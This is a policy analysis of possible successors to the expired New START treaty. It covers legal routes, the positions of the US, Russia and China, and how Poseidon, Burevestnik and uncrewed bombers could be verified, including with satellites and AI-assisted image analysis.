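A ceiling or ban on the new weapons is not binding until the governments adopt it in some legal form. The easiest course would have been to keep New START in force and adapt it, but the two governments had already used the maximum five-year extension in 2021 (Tandon, 2021, *U.S. Extends New START Nuclear Treaty With Russia as Rifts Rise*). The treaty is usually read as allowing only one extension, but its wording did not expressly rule out another, so a determined lawyer might have argued for one before the treaty expired.

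The extension was also unusually easy to approve. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* stated that an extension would not need a Senate vote, presumably because senators were already being asked to approve the article that allowed it. A replacement would not have this prior approval.

### What the commission could have changed

While New START was in force, the parties could change it in two ways. An amendment under Article XV had to go through the same ratification as the treaty itself. The Bilateral Consultative Commission could change the Protocol, the long technical part of the treaty, without ratification, but only if the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". The commission was suited to details. One of its agreements, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, covers how each side should demonstrate the playback of telemetry,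 the data that a missile broadcasts during a test flight.

By that standard, even removing the word "manned" from the definition of an aircraft would have required an amendment. The commission had some power to change the Protocol, which contains the definition, but this change would have created a substantive obligation by bringing uncrewed bombers under all three central limits. After the amendment, the commission could have settled how to exhibit such a bomber or what a notification about it should contain.

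The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) considers a comparable case, an ICBM launched from a train. The committee wanted the Senate to record that such a missile was still an ICBM and would count under the treaty without any change to it. The commission would work out how the rules on bases and inspections applied to trains. If the result differed significantly from the rules for other mobile launchers, the president would have to submit it to the Senate as an amendment.

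Poseidon, a torpedo, met none of the treaty's definitions, so it would have been harder to include than a missile on a train, which already met them. The two governments might have tried to avoid an amendment by agreeing in the commission that Poseidon was a new kind of strategic offensive arm to which the treaty already applied, and calling this an interpretation.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee guarded against using the treaty's commission to cover new kinds of arms without an amendment. Its proposed resolution required the president to consult the committee's leaders at least 15 days before the commission met to decide whether the treaty covered a new kind of arm, so that they could discuss whether the decision amounted to an amendment. It also called for the Senate to vote on any agreement that materially reinterpreted either side's obligations. Relying on the commission instead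 of an amendment looks weak in any case, since Article II limited ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers by name.

### Four routes to a new agreement

The table compares the remaining routes. Its speed estimates are rough and assume that both governments want an agreement, which is not true at present.

| Route | Binding force | US approval | Russian approval | Speed | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
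| New treaty | Legally binding | Two-thirds of senators present | Both houses of parliament | Two years or more | Yes, if negotiated |
| New START's text revived by a new protocol | Legally binding | Two-thirds of senators present | Both houses of parliament | A year or more | Yes, mostly under the old procedures |
| Separate agreement on novel weapons | Legally binding, unless the governments choose otherwise | Depends on what the United States gives up | Both houses of parliament, if binding | A year or more | Only under newly written rules |
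| Parallel political pledges | Political only | President alone | President alone | Days or weeks | Voluntary visits at most |

New START is the best guide to how long a new treaty might take. Obama and Medvedev ordered negotiations in April 2009, their teams finished in March 2010, and the treaty took effect 22 months after the order. The negotiators could draw on START's text and 15 years of inspections, and relations between the two countries were improving. The Senate held more than 20 hearings and approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service. That was six votes more than the required two-thirds. Counting Poseidon would probably win votes for a new treaty, but any restriction on American missile defences would lose them.

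A signed treaty may never take effect. START II, signed in 1993, never did, because the Russian parliament made its approval conditional on American ratification of related agreements about missile defence. Today's parliament is unlikely to block a treaty that Putin has signed, so approval would be harder to win in the US Senate.

Reviving the old text would save negotiating time. A short protocol could declare that New START's articles apply again and then list the changes, such as a new definition of an aircraft and a category for long-range uncrewed weapons. The protocol would still legally be a new treaty, and the Senate would have to approve it. New START entered into force ten months after it was signed.

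Provisional application, under which governments start to apply parts of a treaty before ratifying it, could shorten the wait. In 2010 the two countries applied several parts of New START from the day they signed it, including the definitions, the right to raise new kinds of arms for discussion and the ban on interfering with each other's satellites. Inspections could not begin until ratification. A revived treaty could therefore define Poseidon as accountable within days of signature, but American inspectors would not see one for many months.

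A separate agreement on novel weapons would be shorter, but the Moscow Treaty of 2002 shows the risk of a short text. It limited deployed warheads but relied on START for verification, and START was due to expire three years before the Moscow Treaty's limits took effect. The governments assumed they would arrange replacement verification in time, but they did not. An agreement on Poseidon and Burevestnik alone would have no larger treaty to rely on for verification.

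The approval such an agreement needs in Washington depends on its terms. Under a statute reproduced by FindLaw, the government may not use its statutory powers to commit the country to limiting its armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except through a treaty or with further legislation from Congress. If the United States gave up only the right to build nuclear-powered torpedoes, weapons it does not have, a president might argue that the limit was not militarily significant and make the agreement without Congress. But Russia has little reason to accept such one-sided terms. If the United States offered a substantial concession in return, such as a limit on its Dark Eagle missile, Congress would have to approve the deal.

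Legislation deserves more attention than it gets. The Senate committee's 2010 report said that further arms reductions could come only through the treaty power and called this established law, but the statute also allows them through an ordinary act of Congress. Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva (2025), in *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, point out that the 1972 limits on offensive weapons were set by an executive agreement, which needed only a simple majority in each house. They wrote for the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian experts.

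Republicans lost control of Congress in the November 2026 elections. Democrats in both houses had already introduced resolutions calling for a successor to New START. A simple majority in each house may be easier to find than 67 senators. But many senators would resent losing their power to block a treaty, and the president would first have to want an agreement.

Political pledges need no vote in either country. In 1991 and 1992 the two sides announced deep cuts in shorter-range nuclear weapons through parallel declarations. The United States promised to withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range weapons overseas, and Russia promised to remove non-strategic nuclear weapons from its surface ships and multipurpose submarines.

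Inspections are the main thing that pledges lack. New START gave legal privileges and immunities to inspectors and even to the crews of the aircraft that brought them, which two presidents cannot easily do by announcement. Voluntary visits are possible without a treaty. The George W. Bush administration suggested them in the 2000s as part of a less formal successor to START, and the Vienna Document, a politically binding agreement on conventional forces in Europe, provides for inspections. But it is much easier for a country to let foreigners look at its tanks than inside a base for nuclear-powered missiles.

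### From Putin's offer to the Shenzhen declaration

Russia proposed the quickest route on 22 September 2025, when Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include the treaty's monitoring measures. It also did not cover Poseidon or Burevestnik, which did not count toward the central limits, so Russia could have deployed both without breaking its promise.

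In early October Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded "like a good idea to me". The Russian foreign ministry confirmed on 4 February 2026 that Washington had never formally replied. The next day, as the treaty expired, Axios reported that American and Russian representatives in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits informally for six months and resuming negotiations. Liang writes that Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions but American officials did not.

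Trump announced a different policy that day, writing on social media that American experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" rather than extend New START, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the president wanted a better agreement. He also said that the United States could expand its forces if the president ordered it. On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that Washington had proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability.

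No negotiations followed, and by the summer Russian officials were blaming Washington. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said the treaty had lapsed because the United States wanted to be free to use its spare nuclear capacity, according to the state outlet Sputnik International (2026, *New START Treaty Not Extended*). In August a source told the newspaper Kommersant that the two governments were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (Kommersant 2026, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*). Later that month Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said Russia was still open to dialogue but called the American idea of multilateral consultations unrealistic because China refused to take part (Lenta.ru 2026, *В МИД высказались о продолжении переговоров с США по ДСНВ*).

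On 28 September 2026 Peskov said that talks should have started "yesterday", because negotiating a replacement would take a long time. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) also reports that American officials had denied having any informal deal to keep the old limits. Even so, there was no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers since February. This is consistent with each side holding back because it expects the other to do so, but also with preparations for an increase taking longer than eight months.

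In mid-November the American ambassador to NATO said that all the nuclear powers might take part in a new treaty (RIA Novosti 2026, *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*). Three days later, on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi issued their declaration in Shenzhen. It set no timetable for the promised dialogue on nuclear risks and did not mention treaty talks. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would keep in contact at working level.

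There were still no negotiations in early December. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, called the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient". He noted that the same three countries, with Britain and France, had been holding a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. The personal backing of three presidents may help the new dialogue, but it starts with a weaker mandate than a negotiation would need.

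### What each government wants

The American position concerns the weapons New START did not cover. In Geneva, DiNanno gave priority to accounting for all Russian nuclear weapons, "both novel and existing strategic systems", and addressing the growth of China's arsenal. He also called Russia's larger stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States. Support for covering Russia's novel weapons extends beyond one administration. Gottemoeller (2026), in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits*, argues for keeping the old limits temporarily but agrees that any new treaty must account for Russia's exotic weapons.

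The administration has been less consistent about whether China must take part. In January 2026 Trump told the New York Times that including China would be appropriate but that he "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". In July Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control had to involve all three countries. If Rubio's statement is the policy, an agreement on Poseidon has to wait for China. Trump, who would sign the treaty, described a policy that would let the United States and Russia start at once.

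Russia wants limits on American missile defence and answers demands for Chinese participation by asking to include Britain and France. Its concern about missile defence has grown with Golden Dome, Trump's plan for a missile shield over the United States. Ryabkov also complained that Washington wanted to negotiate "from a position of strength" while reserving the right to exceed the old limits and resume nuclear testing. The war in Ukraine makes agreement harder. The United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the 2022 invasion, and Moscow later said it could not cooperate on arms control with a country it regarded as hostile.

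China argues that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and that those two countries have a "special and primary" responsibility to cut first. On 6 February its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage", but urged Washington to accept Putin's offer. Xi's Shenzhen statement omitted the usual demand for deep cuts, but Trump's account of the Chinese position was less encouraging. According to the Arms Control Association, Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asked China to stop building weapons, it asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his own.

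Gottemoeller thinks Beijing is more open to talks about reducing nuclear risks than about numbers of weapons, and the Shenzhen declaration fits that view. China has also announced nothing like most of the weapons at issue here, so it has less to say about them than the other powers do.

The three positions block one another if each government makes its demands a condition for starting talks. Washington insists on including China, Moscow responds by insisting on Britain and France, and a negotiation about a dozen torpedoes becomes one among five countries with very different arsenals. A US-Russian agreement on novel weapons could avoid this, provided it left overall numbers either low enough for Washington to accept without China or high enough for Washington to respond to China. The second condition would be the biggest obstacle to winning support for a bilateral deal in Washington.

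### Trades that could include the new weapons

Fella and colleagues describe one possible exchange. The United States would reaffirm the line in New START's preamble that recognises a relationship between offensive and defensive strategic weapons, and Russia would agree to include Burevestnik and Poseidon in future legally binding agreements. The problem with this exchange is that the American commitment would have little legal force. In 2010 Pentagon officials assured senators that the preamble did not bind the United States, though some members of the Senate committee still worried about it. Russia would accept a real limit in return for a statement it already received in New START, while Golden Dome went ahead.

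A somewhat stronger offer would be information about missile defences. In her testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Strategic competition in an unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty environment*, Gottemoeller (2026) rejects a new treaty limiting defences but suggests that governments could share information about the systems they deploy. The United States might declare each year how many interceptors it has and plans to build, and Russia might declare its Poseidons and Burevestniks in the same exchange. This would not remove Russia's fear of a large American shield, but it would give Russian planners earlier warning of one. It would also avoid most of the trouble in the Senate, where a committee insisted in 2010 that any new limit on missile defences would need an amendment and a vote.

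The committee took the same view of limits on long-range conventional weapons. A deal limiting Poseidon in exchange for limits on American glide missiles would therefore almost certainly require a treaty or an act of Congress, even if it covered only a few missiles. Such a deal would give Russia more than a statement about defences could, but it would take longer to complete.

A third possibility is a counteroffer to Putin's proposal in which, for one year, both countries would keep to the old limits and Russia would also promise not to deploy Poseidon or Burevestnik. Neither side would lose much, since Russia's newest Poseidon submarine still seems to be on sea trials and a large American buildup would take many months anyway. The main obstacle is that Putin has already publicly called both weapons ready and might not want to be seen holding them back. The governments would also need to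 agree on what "deploy" means for a missile that is kept in a garage beside a warhead store.

Kimball suggests that China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces, "especially long-range missiles and bombers", and add no warheads to existing delivery systems, while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START. This would meet part of Russia's demand about Britain and France. But it raises a similar difficulty, because the first operational Poseidon would break a freeze on all nuclear forces but not one on missiles and bombers alone. The freeze therefore has to name such weapons if it is meant to include them.

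Uncrewed bombers don't require a trade of this kind because neither country has any. Both could accept a corrected definition without giving up an existing weapon. The only uncertainty is whether there will be a binding text to put it in.

### Informal limits, for and against

The main argument for an informal arrangement is that it would gain time. Gottemoeller told the Senate committee that keeping the limits for another year would stop Russia from quickly adding warheads while the United States prepared for China's growing arsenal. She cited a 2023 finding by a congressional commission, on which she served, that Russia's active warhead and missile production lines would let it expand its forces. There is also a precedent for filling a gap between treaties this way. When START expired in December 2009, the two presidents promised to keep working together "in the spirit of" the treaty, and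 New START took effect 14 months later.

That precedent offers limited reassurance, because the 2009 negotiators were only months from finishing. An informal limit is easier to defend when a treaty is expected to follow. Gottemoeller's argument about China also weakens with each renewal, because a one-year limit need not interfere with planning, but a limit that lasted five years would interfere with carrying out the plans. Some Republicans in Congress and in arms control circles wanted Washington to reject Putin's offer or leave it unanswered.

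The more basic objection is that pledges do not settle disputes. Fella and colleagues warn that without clear terms and verification, each side may read a promise differently and accuse the other of breaking it, which could leave relations worse than before. Moscow and Washington have switched positions on whether commitments should be legally binding, and each seems to prefer whichever form leaves it freer at the time. In 2006 Russia wanted a legally binding successor to START, while the Bush administration preferred something looser. Now Russia offers an informal pledge and Washington says it wants a treaty.

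A treaty does not guarantee continued participation either. New START allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but did not provide for suspension, and Russia suspended its participation anyway. Gottemoeller nevertheless credits the treaty with holding Russia to its limits after the suspension, and the agreed counting rules gave American intelligence something definite to check. Informal limits on missiles and bombers can use the same rules, which both countries applied for more than a decade.

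No such shared practice exists for Poseidon or Burevestnik, so an unwritten or loosely worded promise is least dependable for the weapons that New START left out. I therefore doubt one part of Fella and colleagues' advice. They suggest that a binding treaty limit deployed strategic weapons, while political agreements might better handle novel weapons and technologies such as AI. Grouping novel weapons with AI makes sense if the only aim is to move quickly. But a treaty can count Poseidon much as it counts ballistic missiles, whereas software is harder to count, so a political commitment is a more natural place to start with AI. Poseidon and Burevestnik would be better placed in a binding agreement, as in Fella and colleagues' own proposed exchange over missile defence.

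## Checking how many systems exist and where they are

A ceiling of 12 Poseidon torpedoes is useful only if the United States can tell 12 from 16. Under New START, each country declared its numbers, and the other had several ways to check parts of the declaration. Neither could count all of the other's weapons directly, but a false declaration would have been hard to keep consistent for years. Most of that procedure would work for a torpedo that needs a special submarine, but much less of it would work for a small drone.

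### How New START checked a declared number

The procedure is easiest to understand by following one weapon, such as a new Russian solid-fuelled ICBM built for a mobile launcher.

1. Russia first declared the forces it already had. It owed the United States site diagrams within 45 days of signing the treaty, and the numbers, types and locations of its missiles, launchers and bombers within 45 days of the treaty taking effect. The new missile then had to appear as a change to this baseline.
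2. The missile became subject to the treaty when it first left the factory. Russia gave 48 hours' notice so that American satellites could watch. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* lists a similarly visible moment for other weapons. A silo counted once workers had installed and closed its door, a submarine's missile tube once the submarine was launched, and a bomber once it came out of the building where workers had assembled it.
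3. Russia marked the missile with a unique identifier, using its own technology, and entered it in the shared database. If the missile travelled in a sealed launch canister, the treaty presumed that the canister was full from the day it left the plant until Russia fired the missile or removed it for elimination. Russia could not pass off a full canister as an empty one.
4. If the missile was of a type that the Americans had not seen under START, Russia had to exhibit one. Defence IQ gives the American B-2A bomber and the Russian RS-24 missile as examples.
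5. Russia reported when the missile moved to another facility and when crews loaded it on a launcher. Until then it could spend no more than 30 days in transit between declared sites. Once loaded, it could go anywhere in Russia, because both sides thought that mobile missiles were stabilising if the enemy could not find them.
6. American inspectors could visit the missile's base on a Type One inspection, which checked deployed weapons and counted the reentry vehicles on a missile they selected. They used Type Two inspections for places with only non-deployed weapons, such as storage and repair sites, and to confirm that Russia had really converted or eliminated the weapons it had taken off the list.

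Satellites could check parts of the declaration at every stage. New START barred each side from blinding or jamming the other's satellites and from hiding weapons in ways that impeded verification. The ban on concealment did not apply to covers at ICBM bases or to shelters that protected weapons from the weather, because the two governments did not want to disrupt normal operations.

None of these checks was especially strong alone. After American inspectors named a base, Russia had an hour before it had to stop traffic there, which was often long enough to drive mobile launchers out. But an illegal missile had to escape all the checks. It would have left the factory without notice, carried no valid identifier, and needed a building and a crew at a place inspectors might visit. The Union of Concerned Scientists judged that the checks together would reveal any militarily significant breach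 in Russia's mobile missile force, which is a weaker claim than saying they would reveal every extra missile.

### Cooperative technical means

Russia now opposes inspections, so Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, asked how much of this work satellites could do. The Federation of American Scientists published the study in November 2025, three months before New START expired. Morić and Korda propose an interim agreement that would keep the treaty's central limits, data exchanges and notifications but replace inspectors with "cooperative technical means". Each country would expose its weapons to the other's satellites and would not interfere with those satellites.

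The inspecting side would choose a silo and specify a time window. The host would then open the silo door while a satellite passed overhead, to show whether there was a missile inside. The host would open the missile hatches of a submarine in port in the same way. It would also take the cover off a missile's front section and leave the reentry vehicles in view, so that the other side could count warheads. Mobile launchers and bombers would carry large painted codes or other markings that a satellite could read. The agreement would limit the number of requests each year, and the inspecting side would reveal which missile it had chosen only when it was too late for the host to change what was on it. The idea has a precedent in START, which let each side ask the other to display mobile launchers and bombers in the open.

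Commercial images may not be sharp enough for all of these checks. In one image with about 30-centimetre resolution, Morić and Korda could see five bumps in a submarine's open tubes but could not tell whether they were missile canisters or protective water seals. Government satellites take sharper images. In August 2019 President Trump posted a classified picture of a failed Iranian launch, and outside analysts worked out that the American satellite could probably resolve 10 centimetres or less. The host could also help by painting the missile's cover a distinctive colour, lighting the silo, or putting radar reflectors in empty silos, though a host that wanted to cheat could use an inflatable dummy.

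Resolution is often not the main problem, though. The table gives figures from a 1996 US government brief that Morić and Korda reproduce. The best ordinary commercial images now have a resolution of about 0.3 metres.

| Object | Resolution needed to detect it | To identify its general type | To identify it precisely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine or ship | 10–30 m | 4.5–6 m | 0.6–1.5 m |
| Aircraft | 4.5 m | 1.5 m | 1 m |
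| Vehicle | 1.5 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m |

Commercial satellites can therefore identify all three if the object is outdoors when the satellite passes. Their orbits are predictable, so a country could try to load missiles between passes. Morić and Korda cite an estimate that crews need about 12 hours to load a Russian SS-18 missile into its silo, and argue that satellites must pass over more often than that. Radar satellites help because they work at night and through cloud. A truck that drives from one garage to another in ten minutes is much harder to observe.

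The proposal also assumes considerable political cooperation. Both governments would have to recommit to the limits, resume exchanging data and keep answering requests. Morić and Korda consider a refusal to answer useful evidence, and point out that on-site inspections rarely uncovered outright violations. But inspections may have deterred violations, so this record does not show that they were unnecessary.

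At their most optimistic, Morić and Korda think satellites could provide as much transparency as New START did, but they also concede that detection would be less likely at first and that small-scale cheating could go unnoticed. Experience since inspections stopped supports the more cautious view. In January 2025 the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not undertaken any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, but it could not rule out a slight excess of warheads. A force of about 21 Poseidons and Burevestniks would be small enough to fall within that kind of uncertainty, if Russia could hide all of it. Morić and Korda leave "novel delivery vehicles" to a later stage, after inspectors return, so the applications to particular weapons below go further than their proposal.

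### Poseidon: submarines, tubes and spare torpedoes

The submarines would be the easiest part to count because they come from a well-known shipyard and have to return to port. If an agreement copied New START's rule for submarine missile launchers, a submarine's torpedo tubes would count from the day it was launched, and the United States would not have to find out when the first torpedo was loaded. *Khabarovsk*'s six tubes would have counted from 1 November 2025, more than nine months before Nilsen reported the boat on trials in the White Sea.

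New START did not count submarine missile tubes as deployed if they were meant for testing or training. Russia has used *Belgorod* for Poseidon trials and could call it a test submarine for years, keeping its tubes out of the deployed count under a similar rule. The treaty limited test bombers to ten because inspectors could not examine them. A similar cap on Poseidon test submarines would have to be much lower, perhaps one, and its tubes would still have to be counted.

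Confirming the number of tubes is harder than counting the submarines. Ballistic missile tubes stand upright and open upwards, so Morić and Korda's procedure can work for them. Poseidon, at 24 metres, is far too long to stand upright in a submarine's hull, so its tubes must lie more or less flat. Their doors would open at one end of the boat, probably below the waterline, so opening them on request would not help anyone count them by satellite. Inspectors could confirm the number by going aboard once for each class of submarine. Satellites could then be used to watch for the major shipyard work that Russia would need to add more tubes.

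The two sides could avoid checking whether each tube is full by counting six torpedoes for every submarine with six tubes, loaded or not. Morić and Korda suggest similar fixed counts for other delivery vehicles. This rule would slightly overstate the force when a submarine was empty, but Russia would gain nothing by loading in secret. If the agreement counted actual torpedoes instead, Russia would have to announce each loading and carry it out in the open. A 24-metre torpedo would be about 80 pixels long in an image with 30-centimetre resolution, so the torpedoes would be easy to count unless the pier had a roof.

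Spare torpedoes are the main difficulty. Satellites cannot count torpedoes inside a warehouse on Kamchatka, and Vaddi and Acton's proposal to count reloads depends on knowing how many spares exist. The old rules for missiles are a good model. Under similar rules, Russia would announce when each torpedo left the factory, give it an identifier, and count each transport container as full until it had shown that the container was empty.

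Suppose 16 torpedoes have left the factory, 12 are on two submarines, and Russia has fired one in a test. Inspectors at the warehouse should find three, with the identifiers listed in the database. If they find a fourth, they can tell without boarding either submarine that Russia has broken the agreement. If they find three but one has the wrong identifier, Russia at least needs to explain why.

This accounting would work better for future torpedoes than for existing ones, because no foreign inspector watched the reported "first batch" leave the plant. Russia could, for example, declare 12 existing torpedoes and keep four others in an undeclared building. Inspectors could confirm the declared 12 but would have no factory record to show that the total was wrong. The earlier the two governments start this accounting, the fewer torpedoes will have left the plant unobserved.

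Satellites could help monitor the declared stores. For sites that hold nuclear warheads, Morić and Korda suggest covering access roads with compacted sand, laying metal chains across them, or placing radar reflectors beside them. Radar images from two dates would show whether a heavy vehicle had passed in between. The same method could work at an inland torpedo store. It would be much less useful if the store opened onto a quay, where a crane could move a torpedo straight to a submarine or barge without using the road.

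An agreement would also have to deal with other carriers. New START allowed deployed submarine missile launchers only on ballistic missile submarines, which ruled out surface ships and other platforms. A new agreement could similarly restrict Poseidon to named submarines. Russia would want an exception for the surface ships it uses in tests, and it should have to name those ships and announce their trips. Satellites could not detect a launcher on the seabed. They might detect the ship that lowered it, but it could look much like a ship laying cable. The agreement could ban seabed launchers, but the United States would have to rely on undersea sensors and other intelligence to detect them.

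### Burevestnik: launchers, tests and fallout

Satellite images show what is probably a Burevestnik base at Vologda-20, with nine launch pads. But if the launchers can leave their garages, counting the pads does not establish how many launchers or missiles Russia has.

New START's rules for mobile ICBMs fit this case fairly well. Each launcher would count from the day it left the factory and belong to a declared base. On request, Russia would bring all the base's launchers outside during the same satellite pass, each with its own painted code. They would have to appear together because Russia could otherwise move one launcher around and have the United States count it several times. Displaying nine launchers at once would not be much of a burden.

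The drafters would have to change New START's exception for shelters, because it would cover a launcher garage at a missile base. The new text could let Russia keep the garages if it opened them when asked. The two sides would also have to decide whether launchers could move as freely as mobile ICBMs did. Russia would want to move them to protect them from attack, but satellites cannot reliably follow a few vehicles through a forest. Requiring Russia to give notice whenever a launcher left its base for more than a day would be a reasonable compromise, though the United States would not always know if Russia failed to do so.

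Storing the missiles beside a national warhead depot makes the problem worse. Morić and Korda would restrict heavy traffic at nuclear storage sites so that satellites could notice any unannounced transfer. But vehicles may enter and leave Vologda-20 for reasons unrelated to Burevestnik. New START inspectors could not enter warhead stores, and Russia would be at least as reluctant to admit them now. A better rule would require Russia to keep the missiles in a separate building, where inspectors could check their identifiers without entering the warhead bunkers.

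Russia could also hide a few missiles elsewhere. The earth banks around the pads suggest that it takes the danger of an accident seriously, so a hidden site would probably have special buildings and trained crews, which might give it away. But these would be much less conspicuous than a new silo field. Digging each American Minuteman silo produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, while storing a few missiles in an existing military warehouse need not involve any digging.

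Test notices would be one of the simplest measures to add. The United States and Russia still notify each other of long-range ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement that has outlived New START. Burevestnik is a cruise missile, so that agreement does not cover it. A new rule could require a day's notice of the launch site, the expected flight area and the duration. The other side could then position satellites, ships and aircraft to observe. Russia would risk detection if it tested without notice, because outsiders have seen its preparations at Novaya Zemlya.

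Detecting radioactivity could help establish whether the engine ran. In a design that passes air directly through the reactor core, neutrons turn some of the argon in the air into radioactive argon-41, even if the fuel stays intact. But argon-41 has a half-life of about 110 minutes, so only about one part in 9,000 remains after a day. A monitoring station a day's wind away would probably miss it, but an aircraft sampling the air near the route might detect it. Damaged fuel would also release longer-lived substances, such as caesium-137, that distant stations could detect. An engine that keeps the air separate from the reactor might release very little of either.

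After the 2019 explosion near Nyonoksa, Russia's weather service later reported short-lived isotopes of barium, strontium and lanthanum, which suggested that a reactor had been involved. But in the days after the explosion, several Russian stations in the worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests stopped transmitting data. An agreement should therefore not depend on stations that the country being monitored can switch off. Even perfect detection would show only that Russia had run an engine, not how many missiles it had in storage, so it would be more useful for checking a test ban than a limit on the number of missiles.

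### Uncrewed aircraft

New START's procedure would need little change to cover an uncrewed bomber the size of a B-21 once the definition of an aircraft no longer required a crew. The bomber would count when it emerged from its assembly building. It would have an identifier and a declared base, and its owner would give notice if it stayed elsewhere for more than 24 hours. Satellites can monitor air bases and the few factories that build such large aircraft, whether or not the aircraft have pilots.

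Telling variants apart is harder. New START required nuclear and conventional bombers of the same type to differ in ways that satellites or inspectors could see. Nuclear-capable B-52s, for example, have a distinctive fin on each side of the fuselage. The fins are about 30 centimetres long, roughly one pixel in a good commercial image, so a satellite operator would need a sharper image or a clear shadow to find them. A bomber without a cockpit would be easier to recognise because it would have no crew windows.

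A bomber that can fly with or without a crew would look the same either way. If negotiators wanted to count such bombers at full capacity, as suggested earlier, the owner would have to keep them at a separate base or paint an agreed mark on them. Inspectors could look for seats and controls, but a cockpit would not prove that the aircraft needed a crew. An air force could convert a bomber to fly uncrewed by changing its software and communications equipment, which satellites could not detect and inspectors might not recognise.

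New START's allowance for test bombers could also become a loophole. A country would probably start with only a few uncrewed nuclear bombers, so an exemption for ten test aircraft might cover the entire force. Exempting only two or three would be safer, and inspectors should have access to them.

Smaller drones fit this system poorly. Many factories can build them, they can use short runways or ramps, and a country may own thousands of conventional ones. Satellites can count the drones parked outside at a base but not those in hangars, and only a close examination could show which ones have the wiring and fittings for a nuclear weapon. If the agreement bans nuclear drones, as Gottemoeller proposed, the declared number is zero, but inspectors can't confirm that by counting airframes because conventional drones are legal.

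The table separates what satellites could establish from what would need people on site. It assumes that both governments cooperate.

| System | Satellites alone | Satellites with the owner's help | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon | Number of submarines; shipyard work | Torpedoes loaded in the open; road traffic at stores | Number of tubes; spare torpedoes and their identifiers |
| Burevestnik | Known pads and garages; many test preparations | Launchers displayed together; announced tests | Missiles in storage; identifiers |
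| Large uncrewed bombers | Aircraft in the open; activity at factories and bases | Individual aircraft, by painted code | Cockpits; nuclear equipment; aircraft in hangars |
| Small drones | Some aircraft parked outside | Declared aircraft brought outside | Nuclear equipment; stored aircraft, at declared sites only |

### Using AI to analyse the images

Frequent satellite coverage produces far more images than people can examine closely, so Morić and Korda propose that AI software examine them first. Radar satellites would monitor an air base in all weather, and an algorithm would find the aircraft, classify them and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to read the code painted on each bomber. They illustrate the approach with 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base near Ryazan, in which an algorithm detected and classified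 aeroplanes and helicopters. They also propose using software to flag unusual ground disturbances around weapons stores.

Long-established bombers are a favourable case for such software because it can learn from many images. There are only two known Poseidon submarines, and nobody has a collection of photographs of Russian uncrewed nuclear bombers. Developers could simulate images, but a radar image of the same object changes greatly with the viewing angle, and the simulation might omit a detail that the real system depends on. A better source would be the exhibition that New START already required for new types. The owner could leave the weapon outside for several days so that the other side's satellites could record it from different angles and in different weather. This would cost little, though it would also help anyone who wanted to target the weapon.

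Owners can also make familiar aircraft hard for software to recognise. Russia began putting car tyres on the wings of some of its bombers in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres could prevent computer vision software from recognising an aircraft. A person would probably still recognise the bomber. Modern software is better than the systems Moore was describing, but its developers still have to anticipate such tricks or detect them in use. An agreement could treat such deliberate changes as illegal concealment, though Russia could say the tyres protect the aircraft from drones.

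False alarms would be a problem even with accurate software. Suppose a system checks one image a day of each of 100 sites, or 36,500 images a year, and wrongly reports a violation in 1 per cent of them. That produces 365 false alarms a year. If there is one real violation during the year and the system has a 90 per cent chance of catching it, only about one alarm in 400 will be real. Analysts could manage one alarm a day and dismiss most of the false ones by looking at the images, but the United States could not raise every alarm with Moscow.

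Missed objects matter more for a numerical limit. If software detects each bomber 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will find all 50 bombers at a base in only about 36 per cent of images. Repeating the count over several days would correct most random errors but not systematic ones, since the software may miss a well-camouflaged bomber every time.

Neither government is likely to accept the findings of the other's software. Russia could say that an American algorithm was biased or that the Americans had altered the images. Commercial images would help because, as Morić and Korda point out, a government could show them to the other side and to the public without revealing what its spy satellites can do. Matching results from two companies' satellites would be more persuasive. The evidence would then be a dated picture of a particular object at a particular place, which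 Russian analysts could examine for themselves without relying on the software that found it.

The two countries could go further and agree on one algorithm that both would run. That would make its results harder to reject, but Russia could privately test camouflage against it until something worked. A secret American system would be harder to fool, but Russia could more easily dismiss its results. It would be more sensible for each side to keep its own software and use it to decide where to look. A suspicious result would then lead to a request to open a garage or, if the agreement allowed it, a visit. But if the software missed a weapon, no request would follow.

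### Vehicles that are small, mobile or always indoors

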